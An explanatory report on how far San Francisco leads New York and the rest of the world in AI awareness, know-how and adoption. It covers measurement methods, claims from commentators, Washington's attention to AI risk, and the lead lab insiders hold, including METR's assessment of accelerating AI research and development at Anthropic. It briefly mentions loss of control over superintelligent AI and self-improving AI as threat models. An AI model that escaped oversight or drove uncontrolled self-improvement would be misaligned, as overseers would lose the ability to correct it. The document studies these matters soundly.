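# Lags in AI knowledge and adoption between San Francisco, New York and the rest of the world

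## What does it mean to say that one place is ahead of another in AI?

People who work in artificial intelligence often say that San Francisco knows about and uses AI months before New York, and New York before everywhere else. They mean general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Familiar examples are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

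A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given date, and the few companies that train such models are called frontier labs. They include OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Frontier labs mostly keep their models' weights (the numbers that training produces and that the model runs on) private and sell access over the internet. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the models. The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous with an open-weight model in January 2025.

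### Four things that can lag

"Ahead in AI" can mean at least four things. Awareness is what people have heard and believe about AI, such as that a new model exists, what it can do, and what is probably coming next. Know-how is knowledge of how to build or use AI well, including the part that is hard to write down. Model capability is the quality of the best model a developer can make. Adoption is the share of people or firms that use AI in a given period.

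A place can lead in one of these and trail badly in another. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* ranks the United States first in AI infrastructure and frontier models but 24th in the share of working-age people who use AI. By the second quarter of 2026 it had climbed to 21st in use, with 33.0% compared with 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Heute about Microsoft's latest figures.

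Awareness can also run ahead of adoption. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang et al., 2025), a paper from Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, found that Pakistan had unusually high Google search interest in ChatGPT, although only about 10% of its working-age people used AI. Among Pakistanis with internet access, the share was 33%. Search interest is a crude proxy for awareness, but many people probably knew about ChatGPT and lacked an internet connection.

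A place can be ahead in adoption but behind in know-how. Ireland ranked third in the world for AI use in the second quarter of 2026, but only 40% of Irish workers in a separate Microsoft survey said they had received enough training or guidance in AI, as Goron reported in *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption*. The reverse also happens, because where few people use AI, they are often technical people using it for hard tasks. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that coding made up over half of all use of Anthropic's model Claude in India, against roughly a third worldwide.

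There is some direct evidence that know-how is separate from the decision to use AI. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The earlier users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrow tasks, and about 4 after also controlling for model, type of use and country. The result fits learning by doing, but the earlier users may have been more skilled to begin with, and the data leave out people who got nothing out of Claude and left. If practice does explain the difference, a city that started early could keep a lead in know-how after other cities had matched its number of users.

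Model capability differs from the other measures because it belongs to developers rather than cities. Once a lab releases a model to the American public, New Yorkers and San Franciscans can use it on the same day, so a capability lag between the two cities can only be a lag between the developers who work there. Between countries, access can also differ, because AI companies do not serve every market equally. Microsoft found that DeepSeek's adoption was strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus.

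### Lag and point gap

A lag is the time between one place reaching a level of AI knowledge or adoption and another place reaching the same level. A point gap is the difference between their levels on the same date. The two measures can move in opposite directions, but people often confuse them.

In two invented cities, Alder and Birch, AI use follows the same curve. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the city runs out of new users. Birch starts two quarters after Alder. The numbers below are also invented.

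| Quarter | Alder, % using AI | Birch, % using AI | Point gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 quarters |
| 2 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 2 quarters |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 2 quarters |
| 4 | 42 | 18 | 24 | 2 quarters |
| 5 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 2 quarters |
| 6 | 54 | 42 | 12 | 2 quarters |
| 7 | 56 | 50 | 6 | 2 quarters |
| 8 | 57 | 54 | 3 | 2 quarters |

Birch was six months behind the whole time, although the point gap alone would suggest that it fell far behind in the first year and recovered in the second.

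The lag in quarters is the gap divided by the leader's average growth per quarter since it was at the follower's current level. In quarter 4 the gap is 24 points and Alder has been adding 12 points a quarter, so the lag is two quarters. In quarter 7 the gap is only 6 points, but Alder has been adding 3 points a quarter, so the lag is again two quarters.

It follows that the same gap can stand for very different lags. Suppose one place is 6 points ahead of another. If the leader has been gaining 12 points a quarter, the follower is about six weeks behind. If the leader has been gaining one point a quarter, the follower is a year and a half behind. (One point a quarter is a realistic speed: by Microsoft's measure, use across the whole world rose from 17.8% to 18.8% between the first and second quarters of 2026.)

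Measuring a lag in time assumes that the follower moves along the leader's curve, and real places often do not. Misra and colleagues estimated that the share of people in China who use AI rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek's release in January 2025, while the American share stayed around 25%. China's lag was long if measured by the time since the United States had passed 20%, but only months if measured by the time China would need to reach 25% at that pace. A follower may also never catch up. If use levels off at 40% in one city and 60% in another, the gap is permanent and cannot be expressed in months.

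### Surveys

Surveys can cover every AI product at once, and they can also measure awareness and belief, which click records don't capture. But their questions and respondents differ. For example, Misra and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 78% of companies used AI in at least one business function and a Pew survey in which 23% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. Neither number measures the share of people who use AI in a given month. Misra and colleagues also note that comparable surveys are scarce outside the United States.

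Cities can rank differently depending on whether a study counts the firms or the people using AI. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) uses the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, in which San Francisco, Seattle and Miami lead and Atlanta, Chicago and New York show slower growth. A year later, *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share of people who use AI. It ranked Washington first among large metropolitan areas and placed Atlanta among the areas with higher use. Some of the difference may come from the year between the studies, and growth in use differs from the level of use. But a share of firms also gives a bakery and a bank equal weight, and a manager can truthfully report that the firm does not use AI while half the staff use chatbots on their phones.

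Survey results also depend on who answers. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users for its June report and warned that they do not represent the general population. It could reach only existing users, some of whom chose not to reply, and it excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period. People in computing and mathematical jobs made up roughly 30% of respondents, compared with 4% of American employment.

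### Microsoft's device data

Most of the country rankings in circulation come from Microsoft, which can see what happens on a great many Windows computers. Its measure, AI User Share, is an estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI:

AI User Share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a desktop device) × (mobile factor)

Misra and colleagues estimate AI use in each country in steps. They first take Windows users who let Microsoft collect diagnostic data and who spend at least 90 minutes a month on Windows, and count how many visit any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. The 90-minute minimum applies to Windows use, so a single visit to a chatbot can be enough to count somebody as an AI user. Next they divide the number of Windows devices in a country by Windows's market share there, to estimate how many computers and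 tablets the country has in total, and scale the result by population. Last, they add phones, using each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic.

The method assumes that Mac owners took up AI at the same rate as Windows owners, so it will understate AI use in a technology hub if the keenest users there prefer Macs. It also assumes that AI use splits between phone and desktop in the same proportion as web traffic in general. In countries where fewer people than average share their data, which includes parts of Europe, the researchers blend the country's own figure with the world average. If a country's rate of sharing is half the average, the two figures count equally in its estimate, which makes a real lead or deficit look smaller than it is.

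Data are thin for Russia and Iran, and partly for China. Microsoft does not yet count some newer AI services, and it expects wider coverage in its next report to raise China's figure in particular, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, a Finnish summary of Microsoft's report. Part of any jump in China's next figure will therefore come from the wider coverage. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) uses the same source, so finding the same ranking there is not an independent check.

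Estimates of AI use in American counties also depend on modelling. Misra and colleagues place each user in a county by internet address, which is imprecise near county lines. Where a county has few users, their model relies more on neighbouring counties, the rest of the state, and how young and urban the county is. New York County's estimate comes largely from its own data, while the estimate for Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 inhabitants, comes almost entirely from these other sources. Their finding that counties full of young adults use more AI therefore partly reflects the model's assumptions, at least among small counties. To test the model, they removed one state at a time and predicted its larger counties from national relationships alone. These predictions differed from the full model's figures by 2 points on average. No independent county data exist to check either set,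 and a difference of a point or two between two counties deserves little weight.

The measure also counts each user equally, so it would not capture any lead San Francisco has in intensity of use or know-how. An engineer who runs AI agents all day and a retiree who asks for one recipe a month each count as one user.

### One company's logs and the usage index

An AI company knows precisely what happens on its own product. Anthropic draws a sample of about a million Claude conversations for each of its reports and works out where they came from. To compare places of different sizes it computes what it calls the Anthropic AI Usage Index, here simply the usage index:

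usage index of a place = (the place's share of Claude use) ÷ (the place's share of working-age population)

An index of 1 means that a place uses Claude as much as expected for its population. Denmark's index of 2.1, an example from *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), means that it uses Claude about twice as much as expected. India had the second-largest share of all Claude use in August 2025, at 7.2%, but its index was 0.27 because its population is large.

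The index is a ratio of two shares on one date, so it can't be converted into a lag in months. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that workers in one city average 10 conversations a month with Claude and workers in another average 5. A year later the figures are 100 and 50. The first city's index is twice the second's on both dates, although total use has grown tenfold and the lag between the cities may have shrunk from a year to a few weeks. Because the average place always scores 1, a place's index can also fall while its people use Claude more than ever, if use elsewhere grows faster.

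The index also measures only Claude use, so it leaves out people who use only ChatGPT. It can therefore rank countries differently from a broader measure without either being wrong. In the August 2025 data, the United States scored 3.62 and France 1.94, but by Microsoft's count for roughly the same period, 40.9% of working-age people in France used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States.

Anthropic scores countries relative to the world and American states relative to the United States, so California's 2.13 cannot be compared directly with the United States' 3.62. Multiplying the two gives California about 7.7 on the world scale, above Israel, the top country, at 7.0. The figures include San Francisco and New York City only as part of their states.

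Small samples add noise, so Anthropic's rankings exclude countries with fewer than 200 sampled conversations and states with fewer than 100. Noise also creates false convergence, because a state whose figure is low by chance in one sample will tend to have a higher one in the next and appear to be catching up. When Anthropic first estimated how quickly American states were converging, the calculation without a correction for noise implied that most of the gap would close in little more than two years. Correcting for noise raised the estimate to four or five years, and another three months of data raised it to between five and nine.

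Lastly, the index can miss people who switch products. It is based on conversations in Claude's chat service, but coding has been moving from there to Claude Code, a tool in which Claude works through long programming tasks. Anthropic logs Claude Code separately, so a San Francisco engineer who made that switch could disappear from the index while using far more AI than before.

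## Who says that San Francisco is ahead, and what do the claims rest on?

### Three claims, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI and then founded an investment firm, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The series begins, "You can see the future first in San Francisco." He meant the future of AI as the people building it expected it. He wrote that talk in the city had moved over the previous year from $10 billion computing clusters to $100 billion clusters and then trillion-dollar ones, while Nvidia analysts still thought that 2024 might be close to the peak. He guessed that a few hundred people understood what was coming, most of them in San Francisco and the frontier labs.

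Aschenbrenner's claim is about awareness, and mainly about forecasts. He said he based it on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". Anyone in New York could have used the public information, which includes the trends at the core of his argument (the computing power behind frontier models and the efficiency of their algorithms each grow roughly threefold a year). Only the gossip, such as what companies planned to build, required knowing the right people. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) warned that the essays contain a lot of speculation and projection, but called them a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley. The essays are therefore decent evidence of what insiders believed, but much weaker evidence that nobody elsewhere believed it.

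An early belief also has to turn out to be right to count as knowledge. Aschenbrenner expected machines to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and on most written and coding tasks they have. His forecast that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" has not been settled. But one forecaster's success is weak evidence about a whole city. Many people in San Francisco have also made predictions that failed, and nobody seems to have compared the accuracy of a sample of forecasts from there with a sample from New York.

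TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025) summarises an interview of 14 April 2025 in which the economist Tyler Cowen described a prestigious New York event two or three months earlier. He had used the term "AGI" with five well-known people there, and none of them recognised it. Cowen offered this as evidence that people outside the technology world underestimate AI adoption, but the story is about awareness rather than adoption.

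Five people is a tiny sample, but it is some evidence. If half of the guests had known the term, there would be about a 3% chance that five picked at random would all not know it. However, Cowen did not pick them at random, and he would have been less likely to retell the story if three of the five had known the term. There is also no matching story about five well-known people in San Francisco who work outside technology. Knowing the term is a poor test of knowing what is coming, because people who use it all the time disagree about what it means. That same month, Cowen declared that OpenAI's new model o3 was AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attacked the idea as a fantasy (Marcus, in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*).

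Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist who lives in the Bay Area, claims that San Francisco is ahead in adoption and know-how. In a post on X on 25 January 2026, which the link-sharing site frontpage carries in full, he wrote that he had never seen "such a yawning inside/outside gap". He said people in San Francisco were putting teams of AI agents in charge of their lives and consulting chatbots before every decision, while people elsewhere were still asking permission to use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in their workplace chat program, if they used AI at all. He added that the early-adopter bubble might always have been this intense, a caveat that people who repeat the claim tend to drop. In a second post, he worried that restrictive IT departments had created a generation of office workers who would never fully catch up, which would make the difference a permanent gap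 rather than a lag.

Roose's comparison is unfair because it sets the keenest AI users in San Francisco against ordinary office workers everywhere else. San Francisco also has hospital administrators and insurance clerks who need permission to use software, and New York also has people who run agents all night.

Other journalists share Roose's impression. In *AI's Enthusiasm Chasm*, Abram Brown called the difference in enthusiasm between Silicon Valley and other places "chasmic". Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026*, described insiders who complain that the public either thinks AI progress has stalled or sees only a plagiarising machine that produces slop. These reports are not fully independent, because the journalists mostly talk to the same few thousand people.

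None of these people says how many months San Francisco is ahead of New York. The "months" in the popular version of the claim appear to be a figure of speech, not based on any study or original estimate.

### Does the divide run between cities?

In a reply to Roose, Gizmodo's writer accepted that people in the Bay Area ask chatbots for life advice all day, but denied that anyone else was missing much. Roose and his podcast listeners had used AI coding tools to build an app for saving articles to read later, a calculator for how much wallpaper a client needs, and a game that rewards children for housework. The writer considered these neat hobby projects. Most of the work the writer wanted done was physical, such as getting a werewolf dummy to stand up on the lawn for Halloween. Programmers whose employers block the newest tools can also try them at home.

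The reply is least convincing about programmers, since someone who experiments on Sunday evenings will probably learn less than someone who works with agents all week. But it raises the possibility that the rest of the country isn't following San Francisco, because most people may never want agents to run their lives, in which case Roose was describing a local subculture.

Another objection is that the divide is real but lies between users rather than cities. Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led AI work at Tesla and was at OpenAI, said that many people had let one session with the free version of ChatGPT settle their view of AI. *The three realities of AI* (Axios, 2026) reported his claim that he spends 16 hours a day giving orders to AI agents. Axios sorted people into power users, doubters who still think of AI as glitchy chatbots, and resisters who understand it and want no part of it. By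 this account, a New Yorker with a good subscription and Karpathy's habits would be in the leading group, though there may well be fewer such people in New York.

Everything Is Awesomer (2026), a blog, applied the point to founders in May after a trip to San Francisco. The blogger wrote that the city had always seemed far ahead but no longer felt like the only place, because a founder in New York or Lagos now uses the same frontier models and reads the same posts on X. This is an impression too, and it covers access and news, which spread easily, but leaves out whatever people learn from working beside each other.

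One account of Google, a Bay Area company, challenges the idea that San Francisco is ahead. In April 2026 the programmer Steve Yegge described a conversation with a friend who had been a technical director at Google for about 20 years. By this account, Google's engineers were adopting AI about as fast as those at John Deere, the tractor maker based in Illinois. Some 20% were power users of agents, 20% refused to use AI, and 60% were still using chat tools or Cursor, an AI code editor. Yegge thought most of the industry showed the same pattern. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, collected the responses. Addy Osmani of Google answered that more than 40,000 of its software engineers used agentic coding every week. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the post "completely false". A week later Yegge said that Google employees from several parts of the company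 had written anonymously to corroborate it.

Both sides could be right about their numbers. Osmani counted people who use agents at least weekly, which can include someone who uses one only briefly, and he gave no total from which to calculate a percentage. Yegge's percentages came from one friend and describe how heavily people use AI. Google's own logs would settle the dispute. If Yegge is even roughly right, a company can develop frontier models in the Bay Area while many of its own engineers work as they did a year earlier. Yegge blamed a hiring freeze of more than 18 months, saying that no newcomers had arrived to tell Google how far behind it was. If that explanation is correct, know-how spreads when people change jobs, and being near OpenAI doesn't make up for a lack of new hires.

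Hemant Taneja, who runs the investment firm General Catalyst, told an industry summit in November 2026 that the issue was "a handful of companies versus everyone" and not Silicon Valley against the rest of the world, according to the newsletter Newcomer. He was talking about who captures the money, so the remark does not directly contradict Roose. If the same were true of knowledge, an OpenAI employee in New York would be better informed than a start-up founder a few streets from OpenAI's head office. At the same event Qasar Younis, who runs the software company Applied Intuition, urged AI leaders to get out of the San Francisco echo chamber. He compared the local venture capitalists to synthetic training data, which is helpful but liable to produce "really weird outcomes". His comparison is a good reason not to treat San Franciscans who agree with one another as independent observations.

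Many Bay Area residents don't share the enthusiasm for AI. The Los Angeles Times' *At the epicenter of AI* (October 2026) described the region's residents as just as conflicted about AI as the rest of the country. Protesters dressed as killer robots stood outside OpenAI's developer conference. At an event for older people in Oakland, an 81-year-old woman wanted help getting Google's Gemini off her devices, and a 73-year-old man from nearby Hayward downloaded ChatGPT for the first time, nearly four years after its release. These interviews come from a few events, so they cannot show that the Bay Area matches the national average, and a summer survey by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the Bay Area ahead of the rest of California in using AI. The interviews do show that a Bay Area average covers both Karpathy and the man from Hayward, and that some people who avoid AI have heard plenty about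 it.

### Did concern about AI risk reach Washington and New York later?

The Bay Area also has the people who have worried longest about AI. By October 2026, members of a small subculture there had spent about two decades arguing over whether it might wipe out humanity. That month, Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* described a couple of dozen people discussing the subject at a picnic in a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported that such talk had only recently reached policymakers and the wider public. That history is right about the subculture but too simple about Washington, which has paid attention to AI in bursts.

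The American government restricted exports of advanced chips to China before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, as the writer Jasmine Sun pointed out in *my week with the AI populists* (jasmi.news). That was a national security policy, and few of its supporters were thinking about human extinction. Seth Magaziner, a congressman from Rhode Island, told Anusha Mathur for NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* that when he was new to Congress in 2023, Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, told him AI was the most important issue Congress would face. Pelosi represents San Francisco, so this looks like awareness spreading from there, though Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate at the time, represents New York. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* counts three closed AI briefings for all senators and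 nine forums that Schumer arranged in the 2023–2024 Congress.

Attention then faded and came back. In June 2025 members of a House committee asked witnesses about losing control of superintelligent AI and about AI that automates its own research. The Transformer newsletter's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said this would have been unthinkable months before, but conceded that spring 2023 had felt similar. Raw Story dates the next rise in attention to 2026, when Anthropic declined to release its model Claude Mythos to the public. By September 2026 three senators were negotiating an AI safety bill. Sources cited in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in extinction.

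So the length of Washington's lag depends on what one tracks. The argument that AI might be catastrophic took many years to get from Bay Area group houses to Senate briefings, but news of one resignation at a San Francisco company reached Senate negotiators within weeks. In between, Washington probably lacked conviction more than information, since every burst of attention followed something that outsiders could see for themselves.

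Two people have tried to measure how far the conviction spread. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a user of the forum LessWrong had Claude search the web for every member of Congress's public statements on AI, then had GPT-4o score how seriously each member took AGI. About 20 members scored as taking it seriously. Claude found no substantial quotations about AI for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The user checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but called the scores noisy. The method can also miss members who worry only in private. When Mathur emailed members to check how they had been classified in a June 2026 database for NOTUS, enough Democrats objected to the label "critical" that about a dozen moved out of that category. Public statements are therefore a rough guide to what politicians think. Each count also covers a single period, so neither can show when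 views changed.

Washington's concerns also differ from San Francisco's. Sun heard most about data centres, and also about child safety. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* reports that at a private meeting of House members on AI, one asked about federal workers entering sensitive data into chatbots and another about pornography made with a person's likeness. A lawmaker who cares more about these issues than about superintelligence isn't necessarily behind San Francisco.

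Sun called Washington arguably the city most convinced, after San Francisco, that AGI is coming. Yet Sun also reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a leading advocate of AI regulation, first tried ChatGPT only in December 2025. Conversely, in Anchor Change's *Same Reality, Different Worlds*, a consultant who spent a week in Silicon Valley in 2025 found that staff at AI companies didn't know the House was about to pass the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

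There is much less evidence for New York. Beyond Cowen's five guests, it is mostly data on use, which doesn't show what New Yorkers had heard or believed. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* gave New York State a usage index of 1.58 in August 2025, compared with 3.82 for the District of Columbia. BKReader's *New York AI Adoption Remains Below National Average* reported in September 2026 that New York businesses were still behind the country.

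### What would test the claims

Most of the claims are anecdotes about particular people or general impressions from well-placed observers. Only the counts of Congress are measurements, and they cover Washington, which the usual saying leaves out.

| Source | What it asserts | Kind of evidence | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | San Francisco insiders foresee AI progress first | Impression, plus public trends | Score dated forecasts by similar experts in San Francisco and elsewhere |
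| Cowen, 2025 | Prominent New Yorkers had not heard of AGI | Anecdote | Put the same questions each year to people in the same professions in both cities |
| Roose, 2026 | San Francisco uses AI far more intensively | Impression | Compare hours of agent use by people in the same jobs |
| Everything Is Awesomer, 2026 | Founders elsewhere have nearly caught up | Impression | Record when founders in each city start using each new model or technique |
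| Yegge, 2026 | Google's engineers are no earlier than John Deere's | Anecdote, which Google denies | Compare daily agent use in both companies' logs |
| Taneja, 2026 | A few companies are ahead of everyone | Impression, about money | Compare lab staff outside San Francisco with outsiders inside it |
| Los Angeles Times, 2026 | Bay Area residents are as conflicted as other Americans | Anecdotes | Run one survey of attitudes in the Bay Area and nationally |
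| *What Washington Says About AGI* | About 20 members of Congress take AGI seriously | Measurement at one time | Repeat the search on statements from each earlier year |

It would be fairly easy to measure when awareness spread. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) searched the Congressional Record, the official transcript of proceedings, for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in every Congress since 1995, counting each event at most once however often a speaker used the phrase. Someone could do the same for "superintelligence" and "existential risk" in San Francisco and New York newspapers, then measure how many months apart the two cities' papers reached the same rate of use.

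The terms would need to be chosen carefully. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, language about danger rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of the frames (the situations that words evoke) in AI news. But mentions of "AI risk" that didn't specify the risk also became more common. A New York paper could therefore catch up with San Francisco's vocabulary without its readers learning what San Franciscans were worried about.

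## How much earlier do lab employees know things than informed outsiders?

Hemant Taneja's "handful of companies" may be ahead of everyone else in knowledge as well as in money. If so, part of San Francisco's lead over New York is the lead of frontier lab employees over everyone outside the labs, including other people in San Francisco. One AI safety researcher has estimated that this lead is a matter of months.

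### The crystal ball

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris estimated that the private information he would get from a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would be as useful to him as knowing today everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months from now, including rumours.

A lab employee learns a few things much more than ten weeks early, but mostly about their own company, and has to wait for news of its competitors like anybody else. The crystal ball would instead show a little of every company's future. Companies also keep secrets from their own staff. Shlegeris guessed that being a technical employee closes more than half of the knowledge gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive.

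He counted only information that helps with making AI go well, because he runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on AI safety. Other information is useful for betting on release dates. The technology news site The Information reported that in December 2025 four accounts on the prediction site Polymarket made over $13,000 between them by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th. Nobody has shown that the account holders worked at OpenAI, but if they did, they made thousands of dollars from a few days' notice that would have been almost useless to a safety researcher.

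The 2.5 months is a guess, and Shlegeris said he was not very sure of it. It was close to the median view of the lab staff he had asked, but he didn't say how many he had asked, and he wished somebody would run a proper survey. Their agreement adds a little support, since they knew what was inside the labs, but they had to guess how much of it he already knew.

He thought insiders' most important knowledge advantage was in safety practice. Lab staff see how their company trains models to behave, what goes wrong, and how colleagues react to the evidence. His main example was character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. OpenAI publishes the rules it wants its models to follow, and Anthropic publishes research on its models' characters, so the aims are fairly public. The labs have published much less about how they do this training, including how they combine it with reinforcement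 learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Still, inside knowledge doesn't seem to transform people's opinions. Some employees he knew had moderately changed their minds about the risk from misaligned AI, and others told him the private information had little effect on their views.

Shlegeris gave less weight to early knowledge of what models can do, and least to knowledge of algorithms and model design. He argued that the labs have few important technical secrets, because open-weight models are not far behind despite being trained with less computing power and worse data. He weakened this argument in a footnote, where he noted that developers probably trained many open-weight models on the outputs of stronger ones. Those developers can therefore come close in performance while being further behind in know-how.

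He did list algorithmic secrets that would have been useful to know. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data, before DeepMind published them. OpenAI staff also learned well before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on long tasks would not bring enormous gains by itself.

### Known private leads

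In Shlegeris's two most famous cases, the lag was far longer than 2.5 months. OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, about seven months before releasing the model in March 2023. By November 2023 OpenAI also had an early form of the method behind o1, a model released in September 2024 that reasons at length before it answers. The press reported the project's name, Q*, that November, but outsiders could only speculate about what it was. Shlegeris had heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other labs knew the method too.

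In several more recent cases, companies announced a model's abilities long before letting the public use it, so the lag in access was much longer than the lag in awareness. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI said that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, expected its release to be months away. Anthropic published its evaluations of Claude Mythos about a month after it began using the model internally, but did not release the model to the public. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

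The latest evidence comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that had finished training between July and October.

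| What insiders had | When they had it | When outsiders got it or read about it | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, after pretraining | August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| The method behind o1 | By November 2023 | September 2024 | At least 10 months |
| Claude Mythos | Early 2026 | About a month after internal use began | About 1 month |
| GPT-6 Astra | In experiments by late July 2026 | September 2026 | At least 5 weeks |
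| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | September to October 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Up to 2 months |

The list's gaps bias it in opposite directions. It includes GPT-4 and o1 because they were remarkable, so a typical model probably had a shorter lead. But it can't include secrets that never came out. METR also found an Anthropic model from 2022 that the company never released. The only unreleased models from the autumn on the list are Anthropic's, because Anthropic is the company that gave METR access and allowed it to mention them.

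Lab employees can also misjudge models, and having one early is an advantage only to someone who understands what it will do. ChatGPT's success surprised people who had built it, and DeepSeek's V3 model was better than most employees of American labs expected.

### An engineer in New York

Shlegeris is about as close to the labs as an outsider can be. He works in the Bay Area, talks to lab researchers all the time, hears the rumours, and occasionally hears things that sound like leaks of important secrets. His 2.5-month figure therefore measures the effect of working inside a company and leaves out most of the effect of living far away.

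An ordinary engineer in New York is behind lab employees by those 2.5 months plus however far the engineer is behind Shlegeris. Nobody has measured that second lag. It might be a few days for someone who follows the right researchers online, but it could be years for someone who tried the free version of ChatGPT once and gave up.

METR's work at Anthropic gave a group of outsiders a look inside the company, which makes it a good test of how much even the best-informed outsiders miss. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), noted that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, another outside researcher, had also predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

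Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the labs closely, was surprised that the outsiders were surprised. Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for its model Opus 5.5, and people at the labs had been saying loudly that things were speeding up. On this view, the outsiders had the information but discounted it.

Outsiders had some reason to discount lab employees' claims about their own productivity. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that nobody could interpret Anthropic's survey of its staff without knowing what the question was and how long people had spent answering. By October, staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic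 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Going inside the lab mostly let METR check claims against internal data, which an engineer in New York cannot do by reading lab employees' posts.

In the same episode, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two times and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models from mid-July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders learned all this two to three months after the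 August report, almost exactly the lag Shlegeris guessed in May.

But an outsider who could see 2.5 months ahead would still have missed a lot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but defended it by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement.

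This counts against the view that the labs have little secret sauce, since Anthropic evidently thinks it has some. Shlegeris could reply that a secret can be valuable to a competitor but of little use to a safety researcher. But METR wanted this evidence to judge risk, so at least some of the technical secrets of 2026 matter for safety, and his ranking of algorithms last may already be out of date.

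### Early practice

Even someone who could read every document at OpenAI would lack the know-how that employees gain from running experiments, asking colleagues why one failed, and trying again. Employees also practise with stronger models than customers do, and with far more of them.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history by how its staff worked. Until 2023 they wrote code and documents like people at any other technology company. From 2023 they copied short pieces of code out of chatbots, from 2025 they had coding agents edit whole files, and now they have agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic also said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated from this figure that coding agents had more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output,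 if the code was as good and concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the calculation.

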